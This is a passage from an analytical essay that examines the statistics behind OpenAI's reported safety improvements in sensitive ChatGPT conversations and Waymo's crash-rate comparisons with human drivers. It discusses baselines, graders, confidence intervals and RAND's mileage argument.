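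The columns also use different old models for comparison. Production traffic and the challenge sets use the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025, while the clinicians' column uses GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of the August version and no challenge-set scores for GPT-4o, so no one can tell from the published figures how much the choice of old model, the graders and the cases each contribute to the gap between 89% and 39%.

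### Where the challenge cases came from

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its challenge sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. If the August model's score came from the same answers that led OpenAI to choose the cases, regression to the mean would exaggerate the improvement. But OpenAI ran the new sets on the August model afterwards, and it scored 27% rather than zero, which suggests that at least some of the answers were new. The cases could still miss faults that the update introduced.

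The addendum also reports that failures fell by 47% and 44% on two older self-harm sets, compared with 90% and 95% on the new sets for mental health and emotional reliance. The update addressed all three areas, so the way OpenAI built the new sets may explain part of the larger reductions on them. Or earlier training may already have removed the easier self-harm failures.

Results also changed outside the three areas. Failures became less common in eight of the nine other categories of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and slightly more common in the ninth, extremism. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

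### What the clinicians add

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Their ratings are the only check on the automated graders, and they showed the smallest reduction in every area. Clinicians in the same network also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI, so the raters may have shared the standard OpenAI was training toward. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written each response.

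The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. Random disagreement like this makes a reduction look smaller than it is. If each rater misjudged 15% of responses in either direction, two raters would agree about 74% of the time. A true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 10% would then look like a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction instead of 75%. The clinicians' lower figures therefore don't prove that the automated ones are too high.

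OpenAI's text gives no confidence intervals. This matters little for the challenge sets, because with 1,000 independent cases the interval for the 89% reduction would be about 86% to 91%. The clinicians' figures are much less certain. Assuming half of the 677 mental health responses came from each model, the interval for the 39% reduction would run from 23% to 51% if the clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's responses. If they objected to only 10%, it would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase. OpenAI did not publish these rates, so readers can't tell which interval is closer to the correct one.

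### Why the production figures are hard to check

Production traffic is the closest of the three measures to the target population, but relevant conversations are very rare. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% and signs of emotional reliance in 0.03%. Finding 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania would mean searching about 10 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results.

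If the detection system starts picking up a different mix of conversations, the measured failure rate could fall even though the model has not changed. Suppose harmless conversations rose from half to three-quarters of those detected, and the model always handled the harmless ones well. The measured failure rate would then halve. OpenAI gives no sign that this happened, but outsiders don't have the data to rule it out.

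OpenAI made other changes, such as sending sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure doesn't measure the new model alone. It gives only relative reductions for production traffic, without the failure rates before or after, so the number of bad responses the update prevented is unknown.

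### What the agreement and the spread mean

All nine comparisons favor the new model, which is good evidence that the update brought ChatGPT's answers closer to OpenAI's guidelines. Faulty automated graders would not explain the clinicians' ratings, and hand-picked test cases would not explain the production estimates. But the evidence is weaker than nine independent results would be, because OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance.

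The reductions range from 39% to 94%, so no single percentage describes the improvement. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this spread. In mental health, even the wider of the two intervals for the clinicians' result has an upper limit of 64%, well below the challenge set's 89%. Averaging the columns would not show how much safer ChatGPT became for a typical person in crisis, because each column measures something different.

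OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), is even harder to interpret. It reports that "safe-response performance" in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives neither the starting rates nor the number of test cases. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by 75%, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by only 12.5%.

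### Waymo's crash counts

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, it publishes the percentage difference from human drivers and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these approximate counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
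|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

Waymo's own charts show 95% intervals. The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as known, a reasonable simplification because that rate comes from billions of miles. The last row counts crashes in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or death for anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car.

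Three serious crashes are enough to show a reduction of about 85% or more, because human drivers would have had many more. The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10, so the true reduction is probably at least 63%. In Atlanta, they would have had about 2, so zero crashes there is compatible with a rate almost twice the human one.

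The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo requests police reports for crashes that may have been serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. In December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 35, which also implies a count of three. The total did not rise over the next 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, there was a 17% chance of no increase, but late police reports could also have contributed. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%, with a lower limit of 77%.

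The latest peer-reviewed study in this series is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and compares eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the current 82%.

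The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. In the June 2026 data, injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% less common. Waymo's overall reduction therefore depends on how common each type is where its cars drive.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

OpenAI could run its old model on chosen prompts, but Waymo cannot send human drivers on its taxis' journeys. It estimates what they would have done in these steps:

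1. Take police records of crashes and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
3. Count the vehicles involved in crashes, instead of the crashes.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
5. For the injury category, add crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

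The third step corrects a mismatch in units. When two human drivers collide, the national rate counts one crash but includes both cars' miles. Usually only one of the cars in a crash is Waymo's, so Waymo's rate counts the crash but includes only that car's miles. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally, and 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in them. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure instead of the second would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they should.

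The fifth step divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes, which raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, although some human crashes of those kinds probably also go unreported.

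### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. In their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, they left the human figures unchanged and removed Waymo's minor crashes. They read the descriptions that companies must file with federal regulators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. When no two of the three agreed, they settled the case by discussion. They kept the "maybe" cases in Waymo's count.

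| Outcome, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo, 50 million miles | Human drivers, 222 billion miles | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes a person would report | 64 | 900,509 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 330,541 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Death | 0 | 4,895 | 0 | none given |

The reduction in injury crashes is 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, even though the two methods adjust opposite sides of the comparison. The result for all crashes depends much more on judgment, so claims about minor crashes are much weaker than claims about injuries. Without the filter, Waymo's driverless cars would have had 372 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. They would then seem to crash 83% more often, because Waymo's reports include contacts too slight for most people to mention to the police.

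The human baseline also varies greatly with the area it covers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues averaged over a much larger region that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo gave extra weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be denser and riskier. With the regional baseline, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, and its 25 crashes there give an interval of roughly 4% to 58% for that reduction.

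Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles includes minor crashes that no human driver would have reported. That rate is still about 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected human rate of 1.49, a comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. The exact percentage depends on the baseline, but these adjustments alone don't account for the reduction.

### Other objections and the replies

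Many of Waymo's cars drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are at risk. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 19% caused an injury or had unknown injuries, compared with 45% of crashes with people in the car. If the share had been 45% for empty cars too, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

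Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as a stricter baseline, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there by then. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study only partly answers the objection because it did not isolate sober drivers.

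Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that the answer is still unknown. It describes a 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, which a human driver would probably not have done. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often such mistakes occur compared with the human mistakes that the cars avoid. Waymo's total injury crashes measure this balance because they include crashes from both kinds of mistake.

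That reply works only for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticizes federal monitoring of automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates for only one company because the others publish little or no mileage. Even Waymo's mileage figures come from the company itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix alone can't show whether the total crash rate fell.

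### RAND's 275 million miles

For years, the standard objection to any such claim was that nobody could drive enough miles to test it. The objection goes back to a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, which RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) summarizes. They calculated that driverless cars would need to cover the 275 million miles mentioned earlier without a death to show that they match human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage from the report quoted in Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018).

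Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that such estimates use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. The objection matters less here, since human drivers would cause about 55 deaths in 5 billion miles and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 44. Even so, the safer cars would have only about an even chance of passing a one-sided 5% test over that distance.

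Waymo's success with injuries is consistent with this calculation, because injuries are far more common than deaths. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's reduction is also much larger than 20%, which makes it easier to detect.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match RAND's figure, but this means little because RAND's test requires no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. RAND also used deaths per mile on all American roads, including freeways. Teoh and colleagues' data suggest a more suitable baseline of about 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas.

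At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have had none 33% of the time, so Waymo's zero is very weak evidence of a reduction. In 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes, so Waymo could show a significant reduction only if it had been in no more than one. Its count of three serious crashes would include any fatal ones, so it has had between zero and three confirmed fatal crashes. Waymo does not report that number separately on its data page, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatalities.

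In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's message that it was already saving lives. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown quickly, so the wait will be much shorter. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human rate, about 330 million miles would give it an 80% chance of showing a reduction. For now, the objection holds for claims about deaths but not for claims about serious injuries.

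### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Unlike Waymo, which counts injured people, OpenAI counts responses that depart from its guidelines and did not measure what happened to users afterwards. Even an accurately measured 65% reduction in such responses would therefore not show how many users avoided harm. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the crash reports it used, so others can recalculate its rates with different assumptions, as Teoh and colleagues did. OpenAI can't release private conversations about suicide, but it could publish the number of responses it graded, the number that failed before and after the update, and the results of grading both sets with the same method.

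OpenAI's evidence has one advantage over Waymo's, because most of it compares two versions of the same product. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers and combines years of driving under many software versions. This shows that the service as a whole is safer than human drivers where it operates, but not that any particular update made it safer. At Waymo's current crash rates, showing that a new version had halved injury crashes would take about 71 million miles with each version. For crashes with serious injuries, it would take about 4.3 billion miles with each.
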